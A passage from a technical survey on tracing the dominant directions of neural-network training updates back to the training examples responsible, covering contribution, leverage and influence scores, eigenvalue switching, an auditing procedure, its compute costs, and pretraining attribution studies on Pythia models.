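Xu found that in early training, the absolute cosine between a 200-step update and the main direction was about 0.15 to 0.32, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. But Xu had computed the main direction from the same training path. Fifty perpendicular updates would have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.14 with any linear combination of them, so the measured values are less striking than the comparison with random directions suggests.

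Single-batch gradients had cosines of only about 0.0004 with the main direction, no more than a random vector would have. A direction can therefore account for most of the displacement without being noticeable in any one gradient. Finding the examples behind it would require adding up very small contributions over many steps and accounting for the optimizer's effect on them.

Xu attributes the main direction to AdamW, which lets weak but persistent pulls build up by averaging gradients over time, and scales down coordinates whose gradients are large and erratic. The evidence for this is mixed. Replacing AdamW with SGD made the path more one-directional. Between steps 600 and 2,000, one direction held 100% of the squared displacement with SGD and 61.5% with AdamW. However, the SGD models learned much less despite their straighter paths, with final validation losses of 8.1 without momentum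 and 5.1 with it, compared with 1.6 for AdamW.

Xu also varied β₂, the setting that determines how long past squared gradients affect Adam's steps. With every displacement rescaled to the same length, the main direction's share fell from 68.8% at a β₂ of 0.99 to 63.8% at 0.80 and 52.5% at zero. Without rescaling, the share hardly changed, at 83.1%, 79.0% and 81.3%. With β₂ at zero, Adam divides each coordinate's averaged gradient by the size of its latest gradient alone, which can produce enormous steps. In this setting, the parameters moved more than 1,000 times as far, and the model failed a memory task that Xu had mixed into the training data. The optimizer clearly changes the parameters' path, but these tests don't establish that AdamW causes one direction to dominate.

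The main direction also changed during training. The direction for the first 4,000 steps was about 71 degrees from the one for the last 6,000. Xu had doubled the memory task's weight in the loss at step 4,000, so the single direction for the whole run combines two phases with different objectives. This whole-run direction was also about 33 degrees from the net displacement, with between 68% and 72% of the net displacement's squared length lying along it.

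### Following the directions over time

Because the directions change during training, one can recompute them in a window that slides along the run. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) does this with windows of 10 to 30 updates. This takes little compute because it needs only the dot products between the updates. With 10 updates, these form a 10 × 10 matrix, however many parameters the model has. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the stacked updates, and each eigenvector gives the weights for combining the updates into a direction.

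Xu then looked for the largest drop between one singular value and the next. In four runs of a 51-million-parameter model, it came after the second value, and the ratio of the second value to the third peaked at about 1.75. A random walk with equal steps would give ratios close to 1, so this is better evidence of concentrated motion than the 80% figure. The ratio rose during rapid learning, leveled off, and fell below 1.2 around step 7,500.

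The number of leading directions is less certain. In a sliding-window analysis from Xu's drift study, which used a model of the same design, the largest drop came after the first direction in 56 of 72 windows. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Xu reports three leading directions, but chose that number because the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth followed the validation loss most closely. The largest-drop rule gave one or two, depending on the phase of training.

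Window length also affected whether the ratio seemed to change before validation loss did. In the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio changed one checkpoint after validation loss with a window of 10 updates, and one checkpoint before it with a window of 20. GPT-2 showed a similar reversal between windows of 10 and 30.

Xu first interpreted the largest drop as the boundary between learning and noise. The later *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) abandons this interpretation because even the smallest singular value in a window was at least nine times the estimated threshold for detecting a direction against noise. It instead treats the drop as the boundary between stronger and weaker coherent motion. The number of strong directions again depended on the optimizer. The same model had two with AdamW and one with Muon, a newer optimizer.

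The later paper is inconsistent about how these directions relate to curvature. It assumes that the strongest ones align with the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, but then derives that, under steady conditions, they are directions of low curvature. The strongest directions can follow the highest curvature if bouncing across the valley dominates the window, or the lowest curvature if steady progress along the valley dominates.

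### Does the largest motion do the learning?

Removing the x component from every update in the valley would let the loss fall just as much, while keeping only that component would leave the loss at 1 forever. Researchers have run similar tests on real networks by projection, which splits each gradient into a part inside a chosen subspace and a part perpendicular to it.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), Song, Ahn and Yun projected gradients away from the top curvature subspace. According to *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026), this removed a large part of the gradient but had little effect on training speed or final accuracy. Nicolas and colleagues ran a similar test without the Hessian, which takes too much compute to calculate while training a large model. They kept a running estimate of the leading eigenvectors of the per-example gradient covariance and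 removed each batch gradient's component along those eigenvectors before passing the gradient to the optimizer.

Researchers removed 100 directions from a network with 78,000 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, and 200 from an 11-million-parameter network trained on a 200-class image set. Both models reached a slightly lower training loss and a higher accuracy at a given step than with ordinary training. The directions in which examples disagreed most were apparently not needed for learning these tasks.

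The examples behind those directions may still have been important, because they also pull in other directions, and removing a direction is not the same as deleting an example. Nicolas and colleagues also centered the gradients within each batch, so their estimate emphasized the differences between examples over what the examples had in common.

A more direct approach is to measure what motion along each direction does to the model's outputs. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, takes the SVD of the updates and calls the resulting directions modes. Each update is then exactly a sum of modes uⱼ, weighted by the distance aⱼ,ₜ = uⱼ·dₜ that it moved along each one. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, then moving that distance along mode j changes the outputs by approximately

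aⱼ,ₜ · Juⱼ.

Honarvar sums these changes over training and ranks the modes by the size of the total. The parameters can move far along a mode with little effect if Juⱼ is small or if they later move back.

Honarvar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model with public checkpoints from its training. The 51 checkpoints gave 50 updates and 50 modes. Honarvar tested how well a few modes could reconstruct the change in the model's raw scores for every possible next word on 128 new passages. The five modes with the largest effect on the outputs had an R² of 0.73, while the five with the most motion had 0.13. With ten modes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.74, and with twenty they were 0.97 and 0.94. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.88, but they differed among the top modes, which an auditor would examine first.

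Honarvar made this comparison after seeing the main results, and its result depends on how one measures behavior. A model rebuilt from the five modes with the most motion chose the same next word as the fully trained model 8.6% of the time. A model rebuilt from the five modes with the largest output effect never did, and using the top twenty didn't help. R² depends on the scores of all 50,304 possible words, whereas the choice of next word depends only on the highest score.

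In other models, the directions with the most motion can account for much of the change in behavior. Honarvar trained five networks to compress and reconstruct small images. Each run had 1,960 updates, from which Honarvar extracted the 50 modes with the most motion. These modes held only 44% of the squared motion but reproduced the change in the output images with an R² of 0.91.

### Suppressing directions during training

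Honarvar also blocked some directions during training, because reconstructing a change from a few directions doesn't show that the model needed them. The model was a transformer with 13,472 parameters. Each input contained a pair of adjacent symbols and ended with the first of the pair, and the model had to answer with the second. Honarvar trained the model once, found its modes, and ranked them by their effect on the outputs. The second run used the same starting parameters, but Honarvar removed the part of every gradient that lay along the top one, three or five modes.

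Honarvar ran two kinds of control. The first blocked other modes with a similar amount of motion but a smaller effect on the outputs. The second blocked the top modes after shuffling their entries and randomly flipping signs within each group of weights. This preserved how much of each mode lay in each group but changed which parameters moved together. The table gives the accuracy on new inputs at step 7,000, averaged over five seeds. Without any blocking, accuracy was 95.7%.

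| Blocked directions | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on outputs | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Similar motion, smaller effect | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled versions of the top modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Blocking a single direction out of more than 13,000 prevented most of the learning. By step 10,000, accuracy had reached 99.4% without blocking, but only 35% to 48% with the top mode blocked. Blocking directions with similar motion did much less harm, although results varied considerably from seed to seed.

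Honarvar's experiment and the projection tests on image classifiers removed different directions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Honarvar chose directions by their effect on the outputs, whereas Nicolas and colleagues chose those in which gradients varied most. Honarvar didn't block the highest-motion modes as a group, so the experiment doesn't show how much they mattered. The experiment also used only one tiny model, and the blocked runs might have recovered with longer training.

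Leading update directions can have a recognizable function even when they are spread across the whole network. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Some of these models "grok": they first memorize the training examples and only later learn to answer new ones. In all 12 runs that grokked, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the recent updates shrank by a factor of at least 15. The gap shrank by a comparable amount in only one of the 24 control runs.

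Xu then moved the trained parameters slightly along a leading direction and measured which inputs the change affected most. For addition, the effect followed a single regular wave across the inputs, but no simple wave described it for x² + y². The directions were not confined to any one attention head, the unit that controls how a transformer combines information from different positions. The largest share in any single block of a head's weights was about 14%.

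Xu also compared the update SVD with the SVD of displacements from the start and with the singular values of individual weight matrices. All three changed at similar times. This timing is useful for detecting a transition, but it doesn't mean they identify the same direction or that the same examples are responsible for each.

### Leverage of a weight change

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, uses the word "leverage" for a property of a direction, not of a training example. For a weight change Δ, Shiromani's leverage is

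ρ = ΔᵀFΔ / average of rᵀFr,

where F is the Fisher matrix and the average is over random weight changes r of the same length. The numerator is proportional to how much a small move along Δ changes the model's predictions. A value of 100 means that such a move changes them 100 times as much as a random one of the same size. Unlike leverage in regression, ρ says nothing about individual examples, so a high value doesn't show which of them produced the weight change.

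Shiromani measured how net displacement relates to curvature. At the end of the first stage of pretraining for the open language model Olmo-3, the net displacement over the last 30,000 to 1 million steps had a leverage of 0.6 to 1.5 on prose. This is about the same as a random direction, so these long displacements were not directions of unusually high curvature for prose. Displacements from supervised fine-tuning had a leverage of about 5. Those from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had leverages from 378 to 22,570 across several models.

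The score describes the effect of a small further move from the final checkpoint, so this result doesn't mean that pretraining taught the model nothing. The score also depended on the training window and the text. Over the last 814 steps, the leverage was between 3.9 and 15 on prose and about 750 on mathematics.

### Choices that change the directions

All four directions depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. In the valley, replacing x with x′ = 10x turns the loss into ½(x′² + y²), which curves equally in every direction and so has no top curvature direction. The same change makes the recorded updates ten times as long along x′.

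The same thing can happen in real networks. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If you multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the model's outputs stay the same, but its gradients and Hessian change. Leaving out some of the layers can also change which direction comes first.

Checkpoint spacing matters because motion that reverses between two checkpoints disappears from the update. In the valley, saving only every second step would hide the bouncing and make the leading update direction y instead of x. The number of checkpoints also limits the number of directions, since 50 updates can't give more than 50.

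Honarvar measured the effect of checkpoint spacing on small transformers trained for 100,000 steps. An average of two modes accounted for 90% of the output effect when checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and three when they were 100 steps apart. Although the number of modes was fairly stable, their directions changed with the spacing. The five leading modes at 100-step spacing had an overlap of 0.85 with those at 200-step spacing, 0.74 at 500 and 0.53 at 1,000, where 1 would mean the same subspace. Individual directions can be less stable than the subspace they span, especially when neighboring eigenvalues are close. Two auditors who analyzed the same run with different checkpoints could therefore agree on how many directions mattered and still trace "the first direction" to different examples.

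## Three ways an example can be responsible for a direction

An example's contribution measures how much it pushed the parameters along a direction, its leverage measures how much it made the direction stand out in the decomposition, and its influence measures how much the direction would turn if the example's weight changed. An example can rank at the top on one of these scores and at the bottom on another, so two auditors who agree on a direction can still disagree about which examples are behind it.

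All three depend on how far an example's gradient extends along a direction. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i and vⱼ for the j-th direction, a unit vector. Then −gᵢ is the example's descent vector, the way a training step on that example alone would move the parameters, and

zᵢⱼ = −gᵢ · vⱼ

is the signed length of the descent vector along vⱼ.

A two-parameter model trained on ten examples shows how the scores differ. Eight of the examples each have the descent vector (1, 0). The other two, "the pair", each have (0, 3). Training takes one SGD step on all ten, with the learning rate set so that the parameters move by the sum of the descent vectors, (8, 6).

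### Contribution

An example's contribution is the signed distance that its own gradient steps moved the parameters along a direction v:

cᵢ(v) = −Σ (ηₜ / b) · gᵢ(θₜ)·v, summed over the steps t whose batch included example i.

With plain SGD, the contributions of all the examples add up to how far training moved the parameters along v. An example with a negative contribution pushed the parameters the other way.

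The step (8, 6) is 10 units long and points along (0.8, 0.6). Each of the eight examples moved the parameters 0.8 units in that direction, and each of the pair moved them 1.8 units. Although each of the eight contributed less than half as much as either member of the pair, together they contributed 6.4 of the 10 units, or 64%, so a list of the top two contributors would leave out most of the step.

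An auditor who has only the saved checkpoints must use the gradient at each checkpoint for all the steps around it. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), which selects training data for models that handle images and text, divides training into snapshots in this way. It measures how well an example's gradient aligns with a reference example's gradient at each snapshot, then adds up the results. To measure contribution, the auditor replaces the reference gradient with the direction v. For Adam, the auditor must also replace the example's gradient with the example's share of the actual step.

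Some scores add up across examples but are not contributions in this sense. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also assumes SGD and splits each batch's score exactly among its examples. But an example's score depends on the rest of its batch and includes a penalty that grows with the squared length of the gradient. Mislabeled examples tend to have long gradients, so the penalty lowers their scores. Contribution has no such penalty, and doubling the length of an example's gradient doubles its contribution.

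### Leverage

Stack the gradients of all n examples at one checkpoint as the rows of a matrix G, with the decomposition G = UΣVᵀ. The leverage of example i in direction j is the square of its entry in the j-th left singular vector:

uᵢⱼ² = zᵢⱼ² / σⱼ².

The denominator σⱼ² is the sum of zᵢⱼ² over all the examples, so an example's leverage is its share of the total squared length along vⱼ. Its leverage for the k leading directions together is the sum of the squares of the first k entries in its row of U. This leverage lies between 0 and 1, as in regression, and adds up to k over all the examples.

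In the ten-example dataset, the total squared length is 8 × 1² = 8 along the horizontal axis and 2 × 3² = 18 along the vertical, so the leading uncentered gradient direction is (0, 1). Each of the two vertical examples has a leverage of 9/18 = 0.5, and the other eight have none. The pair alone determines the leading direction, even though the other eight account for most of the motion, because squaring gives long gradients disproportionate weight.

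Centering subtracts the average descent vector, (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (0.2, −0.6) for each of the eight and (−0.8, 2.4) for each of the pair. These vectors all lie on one line, with the two groups on opposite sides of the origin. Each of the pair now has a leverage of 0.4, and each of the eight has 0.025.

*REMIND* (2026) uses a closely related score to train medical models on patients who lack some kinds of data. It takes the top eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between the examples' output gradients, which gives each example a weight. The weighted combination of examples dominates the updates. If patients with common sets of data types align with this combination and patients with rare sets don't, the model is undertrained on the rare groups. Squaring the weights would give each example's leverage in the leading direction.

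A neural network usually has more parameters than training examples. If no example's gradient is a combination of the others, every example has a leverage of 1 once all the directions count, which makes the score useless. One remedy is to keep only the leading k directions. Another is the ridge version, which adds a positive constant α:

hᵢ = gᵢᵀ(GᵀG + αI)⁻¹gᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ² · σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + α).

A direction counts almost fully if σⱼ² is far above α and hardly at all if σⱼ² is far below it. With α = 10, each example in the pair has a ridge leverage of 0.32 and each of the eight has 0.056. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) builds a regularized hat matrix of this kind from a network's gradients. The paper treats the diagonal entries as leverage and the off-diagonal entries as the influence of one example on another.

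Leverage computed from loss gradients depends on an example's target, unlike leverage in regression. For squared loss, an example's loss gradient is its residual times the gradient of the model's output, apart from the sign. An example that the model fits exactly therefore has a zero row in G and no leverage, however unusual it is. To get a leverage that ignores the size of the error, the auditor has to build G from output gradients instead. Geertsema and Geertsema show that the same substitution removes the residual from an influence calculation.

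### Influence on the direction

To find how an example's weight affects the direction itself, give each example a weight wᵢ, initially 1, and consider the matrix K = Σ wᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the directions vⱼ, and its eigenvalues are λⱼ = σⱼ². The statistician Frank Critchley published formulas in 1985 for how one observation affects the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. Calder (1986), in *Influence Functions in Multivariate Analysis*, derives them in several ways. For uncentered gradients, they become

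dλ₁/dwᵢ = zᵢ₁²

dv₁/dwᵢ = Σ zᵢ₁zᵢⱼ / (λ₁ − λⱼ) · vⱼ, summed over the other directions j.

(Critchley's version subtracts λ₁ from the first expression, because adding weight to one member of an average dilutes the rest.)

Both formulas follow from differentiating the equation Kv₁ = λ₁v₁ with respect to wᵢ, which gives

gᵢ(gᵢ·v₁) + K·dv₁/dwᵢ = (dλ₁/dwᵢ)v₁ + λ₁·dv₁/dwᵢ.

Taking the dot product of both sides with v₁ cancels the dv₁/dwᵢ terms and leaves the formula for the eigenvalue. Taking the dot product with vⱼ instead gives zᵢ₁zᵢⱼ = (λ₁ − λⱼ) times the component of dv₁/dwᵢ along vⱼ. Dividing by λ₁ − λⱼ gives the formula for the eigenvector.

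An example can strengthen a direction, rotate it, or both. Its leverage is its strengthening effect divided by λ₁. To rotate v₁, it must have components along both v₁ and some other direction. The rotation is inversely proportional to the eigengap, the difference between the two directions' eigenvalues.

Every example in the ten-example dataset lies on an axis, so none of them rotates the leading direction. Suppose we add an eleventh, with the descent vector (1, 1). The eigengap is 18 − 8 = 10, so the formula predicts a rotation of 1/10 of a radian, or 5.7 degrees. The exact rotation is also about 5.7 degrees. A small eigengap makes the direction unstable and the formula inaccurate. If we shorten the pair's vectors to (0, 2.1), the gap falls to 0.82, and the same new example rotates the leading direction by 34 degrees, while the formula predicts 70.

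The formula also doesn't detect when two directions swap order. Calder proved that deleting an observation that lies exactly on one of the axes leaves every axis unchanged but can change their order. If we delete one of the original pair, the eigenvalue for (0, 1) falls from 18 to 9, which is still more than 8, so the leading direction stays the same. If we delete both, the eigenvalue falls to zero and the leading direction changes by 90 degrees, even though each of the pair had a rotation influence of exactly zero.

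These deletions only remove rows from G, so they don't reproduce the effect of retraining without the examples.

### Choosing a score

The table shows what happens when the pair's descent vectors change and the other eight stay the same.

| Descent vectors of the pair | Leading direction | Leverage of each | Joint contribution along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) and (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 6 |
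| (0, 3) and (0, −3) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2) and (0, 2) | undefined, since both eigenvalues are 8 | undefined | 4 |

With (0, 3) and (0, −3), the pair still determines the leading direction but produces no net movement along it. Leverage depends on squares, so it is the same whether two examples push together or cancel out. An auditor who wants to know what moved the model therefore needs contribution. Leverage is better for finding a small set of examples with distinctive gradients, including ones that conflict with each other. Influence on the direction is mainly a check on the other two, because there is little point in explaining a direction that slightly different data would change.

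Leverage is also a poor guide to large groups, a problem known in regression as masking. If we replace the pair with 100 identical examples whose descent vector is (0, 1), only those examples contribute to the vertical axis, and its eigenvalue is 100, compared with 8 for the horizontal axis. Yet each of the hundred has a leverage of only 0.01, while each of the eight has a leverage of 0.125 in the horizontal direction, so a ranking by total leverage in both directions would put the hundred below the eight. Contribution is also divided among the hundred, at one unit each, but the group's total of 100 is easy to see once we know which examples belong together.

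Conversely, a single example can create a direction of its own. Calder analyzed seven body measurements from 33 students, one of whom had hand and wrist figures that seemed to have been entered in the wrong order. The fourth principal direction of the data was due to that student alone and disappeared when Calder removed the student. The sixth direction turned by 69 degrees, whereas the influence formula gave an estimate of 7.

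### When eigenvalues are close

In Calder's measurements of 160 turtles, the third and fourth eigenvalues were 0.187 and 0.175. Removing one turtle swapped the order of their directions, so Calder's comparison matched the old third direction with the new third, which was mostly the old fourth. Both directions therefore appeared to turn by 82 degrees, while the formula gave about 4.

Removing another turtle turned both directions by 22 degrees, and this time the formula's result matched. But the two directions had turned almost entirely within the plane they span. When Calder left out the term of the formula that involves the gap between the two directions, the squared influence on the third direction fell from 0.147 to 0.0003, because the plane itself had barely moved.

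This suggests scoring examples by their effect on a whole subspace. Tanaka worked on this in the 1980s, and Prendergast (2008), in *A note on sensitivity of principal component subspaces*, used later expansions by Tanaka and Castaño-Tostado to derive a simple score. For a subspace S spanned by k of the directions, it is

(1/k) · Σ zᵢⱼ²zᵢᵣ² / (λⱼ − λᵣ)², summed over every j in S and every r outside it.

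The score doesn't include eigenvalue gaps between directions inside S, so it is defined even when those directions have equal eigenvalues. In the ten-example dataset with the pair at (0, 2), there is no single leading direction, but the plane spanned by both axes is well defined.

The score needs only one decomposition. Prendergast tested it on the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples. Recomputing the two leading directions without each sample in turn took about 2,950 seconds, while computing the score took 29 seconds. The two methods' rankings of the samples had a correlation of 0.993, and the correlation stayed above 0.9 for every subspace of up to 15 directions.

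However, an example that lies entirely inside or entirely outside the subspace scores zero, no matter how long its gradient is. The hundred identical examples would all score zero for the vertical direction. Prendergast's score therefore measures stability and can't replace leverage in a search for the examples behind a direction.

Switching has a cheap test of its own. Keep the old directions and measure how much squared length remains along each after a deletion. For uncentered gradients this is

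λⱼ · (1 − the deleted examples' total leverage in direction j).

If these numbers are in a different order than they were originally, two directions have probably switched. Deleting one of the original pair leaves 9 and 8, in the same order as before, but deleting both leaves 0 and 8, which reverses the order.

In *A note on switching eigenvalues under small perturbations*, Masioti, Li-Wai-Suen and colleagues (2022) proposed a test of this kind for any method based on the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. In a dataset of seven fatty acids in 96 commercial oils, removing one oil gave second and third eigenvalues of 9.850 and 9.545. These looked normal because software always sorts eigenvalues from largest to smallest. But the values along the old second and third directions were 9.599 and 9.816, which showed that the two directions had switched order. Seven of the 96 oils caused a switch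 when removed, and for at least one of them the usual influence estimate was close to zero.

Masioti and colleagues recommend computing the exact effect for the flagged observations, using the fast estimate for the rest, and moving the cutoff if a switch occurs across it. In the oil data, the result would depend on single oils with two directions kept, but not with three. They warn against simply deleting the responsible observations, because others may then cause switches.

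Rotation can also be checked without a new decomposition, using bounds from *A Comparative Study of Approximations for Perturbation Analysis of Principal Components* (Bénasséni and Mom, 2025). Let K′ be the matrix after a deletion, v an estimate of one of its eigenvectors, and q = vᵀK′v. Let η be the length of K′v − qv, which would be zero for an exact eigenvector. If all the other eigenvalues of K′ are more than c away from q, and η is less than c, the sine of the angle between v and the true eigenvector is at most η/c. The bound is tight when the eigenvalues are far apart, but when they are close, it may be hard to find a c that satisfies both conditions.

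An auditor can also calculate the directions with robust methods, which limit the effect of outliers. Croux and Haesbroeck (2000), in *Principal component analysis based on robust estimators*, compared several such methods and favored S-estimators, which resist outliers without losing much precision on clean data. An auditor looking for a few planted examples shouldn't rely on the robust directions alone, since they may leave out the effect of those examples. Comparing them with the ordinary directions may be more useful, because a direction that appears only in the ordinary analysis probably depends on a few unusual examples. These methods suit data with far fewer dimensions than a network has parameters, so the auditor would have to compress the gradients first.

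### When similar examples hide one another

Adding up the effects of removing examples individually sometimes gives a good estimate of the effect of removing them together. For the five turtles with the most influence on the largest eigenvalue, Calder added up the changes from removing each one alone and got 19,626. Removing all five together changed the eigenvalue by 20,350.

Adding up first-order effects worked less well in a small dataset of 20 soil samples that Bénasséni and Mom analyzed. Removing three of the samples reduced the largest eigenvalue from 82.3 to 55.4, but the first-order estimate was 61.2. Almost all of the error arises because the three samples lie at nearly the same point along the main direction, so deleting them together moves the average away from them. An uncentered gradient matrix avoids this error because no average is subtracted from it. A better approximation,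 which first estimates the new direction and then measures the remaining data along it, gave 55.3 for the soil samples.

For gradients, the more basic problem is finding the group in the first place. The off-diagonal entries of the leverage matrix can help. For examples i and m, the entry is

hᵢₘ = Σ uᵢⱼuₘⱼ, summed over the leading k directions.

Among the hundred identical examples, every such entry is 0.01, but dividing it by √(hᵢᵢhₘₘ) gives 1, the maximum, which means the two examples point the same way within the leading subspace. For the pair (0, 3) and (0, −3), the result is −1. The auditor can cluster the examples by these normalized values and add up the leverage of each cluster. The hundred identical examples form a cluster with a total leverage of 1 in the vertical direction, which ranks them above everything else.

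The greedy search from regression also works here, and it is much faster because recomputing an SVD doesn't require retraining the model. Deleting one of the original pair raises the other's leverage from 0.5 to 1, so the search would remove that one next. But the search is slow for large groups, because removing the first of the hundred raises the leverage of each of the others only from 1/100 to 1/99. Clustering first and then deleting whole clusters avoids this slowdown.

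Both methods could miss planted examples that share a purpose but have different gradients. Clustering also needs a threshold for how similar two gradients must be, and the choice of threshold can split a planted group or merge it with similar harmless examples.

### The procedure, step by step

The procedure below combines parts of checkpoint-based attribution, regression diagnostics and the sensitivity analysis of principal components. No single paper appears to describe all of it, and there is more evidence for the individual parts than for the combination.

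1. Save checkpoints throughout training, including early ones, along with the learning rates, the contents of each batch and the optimizer's state. By the end of training, examples that the model has learned have small gradients, and the ones that remain large often belong to noisy or difficult examples. *TAKE* (2026), a method for condensing text datasets, therefore collects gradient lengths over the whole run and rescales them so that they add up to 1 at each checkpoint. This is reasonable for a ranking, but contributions should keep their original lengths, or they will no longer add up to the distance moved.

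2. Compute each example's gradient and compress it by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to produce a few thousand numbers. This roughly preserves dot products. With 4,096 numbers, the typical error in the cosine between two gradients is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. That is good enough for finding strong directions among the gradients, but not for measuring weak contributions. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the cosine between a single-batch gradient and the main direction of motion was only about 0.0004, so the error would be about 40 times as large as the quantity of interest.

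3. Find the directions. The rows of the matrix can be per-example gradients or the updates between checkpoints, and the auditor should decide which to use, and whether to center them, before looking at any examples. If the rows are updates, the left singular vectors show which periods of training were responsible, and the auditor still has to divide each period among its examples. Choose a number of directions k that leaves a wide eigengap after the last one.

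4. Score the examples. For contributions, recover the full direction v, which is a weighted sum of the rows before compression. Then measure how fast each example's loss falls as the parameters move along v. This slope is exactly zᵢ, and a technique called forward-mode differentiation computes it without forming the example's gradient. Calculate leverage from the compressed gradients, for single examples and for clusters, and read examples from both ends of the contribution ranking.

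5. Resample the data to check stability. Draw n examples at random with replacement, recompute the directions, and repeat many times. Compare whole subspaces as well as single directions. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the leading subspaces of each layer's gradient for a similar reason, since noise and many weak directions often dominate the cosine between two full gradients.

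6. Test the ranking by deletion. Retrain without the top-ranked group, without a random group of the same size, and on all the data, using the same initial parameters and number of steps for each comparison and several random seeds overall. Measure how far each run moves along the original v. If the ranking is right, removing the top group should change that distance much more than removing the random group. Then decompose the new runs to see whether v is still among their leading directions.

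Calder's simulations offer a rough baseline for the leverage scores in step 4. In datasets of 150 observations from a normal distribution, removing the most influential observation changed an eigenvalue by more than about 8% in only one dataset in twenty. This proportional change is approximately the observation's leverage. Under the same assumptions, the leverage threshold for 10,000 observations is about 0.002. Real gradients probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, so many harmless examples may exceed this threshold.

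Resampling can reveal a weakness that deleting single examples doesn't. In the ten-example dataset, the leading direction survives the deletion of any one example. But if we draw ten examples at random with replacement, it remains the leading direction in only 62% of samples, those with at least two draws from the pair. In another 27%, exactly one draw comes from the pair, and the eigenvalues are equal at 9 each. In the remaining 11%, no draws come from the pair, and (1, 0) becomes the leading direction. The plane spanned by both directions is the same in 89% of samples, so an auditor could trust the plane more than the leading direction, and should report the examples behind both of its axes.

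### What it costs

Computing every example's gradient at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as one pass through the data during training. Restricting the calculation to the last layer takes much less. *TAKE* does this, using the fact that an example's gradient in that layer is the product of two short vectors, the error signal at the output and the layer's input. However, the auditor then sees only directions in that layer.

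The gradients would take too much space to store without compression. For a model with 124 million parameters, a million gradients at two bytes per number would fill 248 terabytes. Projecting each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces this to about 8 gigabytes, and keeping one bit per number reduces it to half a gigabyte. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) stores one-bit projections so that later queries don't require another pass through the training data. The same stored projections would also work for leverage, clustering and resampling.

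The full matrix of pairwise leverages is also too large for most datasets. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* uses a few summary quantities instead of building a matrix that would have nearly 10 trillion entries. An auditor can get the singular vectors from the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of dot products between the compressed coordinates, and compute pairwise leverages only for the examples that a first ranking or a quick clustering picks out.

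Retraining usually takes the most compute. Testing one group against one random control and the full data, with five seeds each, takes 15 training runs. That may be practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but not for pretraining a large model. In pretraining, the auditor could instead continue training from a late checkpoint with and without the group, but this would measure only the examples' effect after that checkpoint.

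## What direction-level attribution has found in real training runs

Three studies have carried out parts of this procedure on real networks. One scored examples against the path to the final parameters in language model pretraining, another against directions shared among fine-tuning gradients, and the third against the steepest direction of the loss in image classifiers. None reports retraining a model without the examples it singled out, so they don't show what deleting those examples would do.

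### Progress toward the final parameters

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* scores each example by how much its step reduced the distance to the parameters that the run eventually reached. Write θ* for those final parameters and Δₜ for the update θₜ₊₁ − θₜ. The score of a whole batch is the fall in squared distance,

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖² = 2Δₜ·(θ* − θₜ) − ‖Δₜ‖².

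The right side comes from replacing θₜ₊₁ with θₜ + Δₜ and expanding the square. Over a whole run, the batch scores add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters, because the intermediate distances cancel.

So far this holds for any optimizer. To divide a batch's score among its examples, the researchers assume plain SGD, under which Δₜ is a sum of separate steps δᵢ, each pointing against one example's gradient. Example i then gets

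2δᵢ·(θ* − θₜ) − δᵢ·Δₜ = δᵢ·[(θ* − θₜ) + (θ* − θₜ₊₁)].

The bracket is the sum of the remaining displacements before and after the step. The score is therefore the example's contribution along the remaining path, multiplied by the bracket's length.

Suppose a model has one parameter, 10 units short of its final value, and the two examples in a batch move it by 3 and −1. The distance falls from 10 to 8, and its square falls by 36. The bracket is 10 + 8 = 18, so the examples score 3 × 18 = 54 and −1 × 18 = −18. The researchers call examples with negative scores opponents.

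Public models come with checkpoints saved mostly 1,000 steps apart, not with every θₜ. The researchers therefore compute each gradient at the last checkpoint before the example's step, and replace Δₜ with the movement from that checkpoint to the next. Although this movement usually covers 1,000 steps instead of one, using it in the bracketed form is equivalent to measuring the remaining path from the midpoint between the two checkpoints, which is a reasonable average for the interval.

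To test the shortcut, they retrained three stretches of a 70-million-parameter model, saved the parameters at every step, and compared the approximate scores with the exact ones. The correlation was 0.62 for the 1,000 steps after step 1,000, 0.81 for those after step 10,000, and 0.95 for those after step 100,000. The shortcut is least accurate early in training, when the parameters move furthest between checkpoints.

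These correlations don't test the assumption of plain SGD, because both sets of scores rely on it. The actual models used an adaptive, Adam-type optimizer, and the GPT-2 experiment by Deng, Hu and colleagues suggests that the mismatch can be serious. However, the sign of a score means the same thing under any optimizer. A positive score means that the example's loss would start to fall if the parameters moved slightly along the remaining path.

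### From literature to science

The researchers applied the score to 18 training runs of Pythia and PolyPythia, two related sets of language models with public checkpoints and training data. Six of the runs produced Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other twelve produced PolyPythia models with 160 million or 410 million parameters, and differed in their initial parameters, the order of the data, or both. Each run had 154 checkpoints, and each example was a sequence of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

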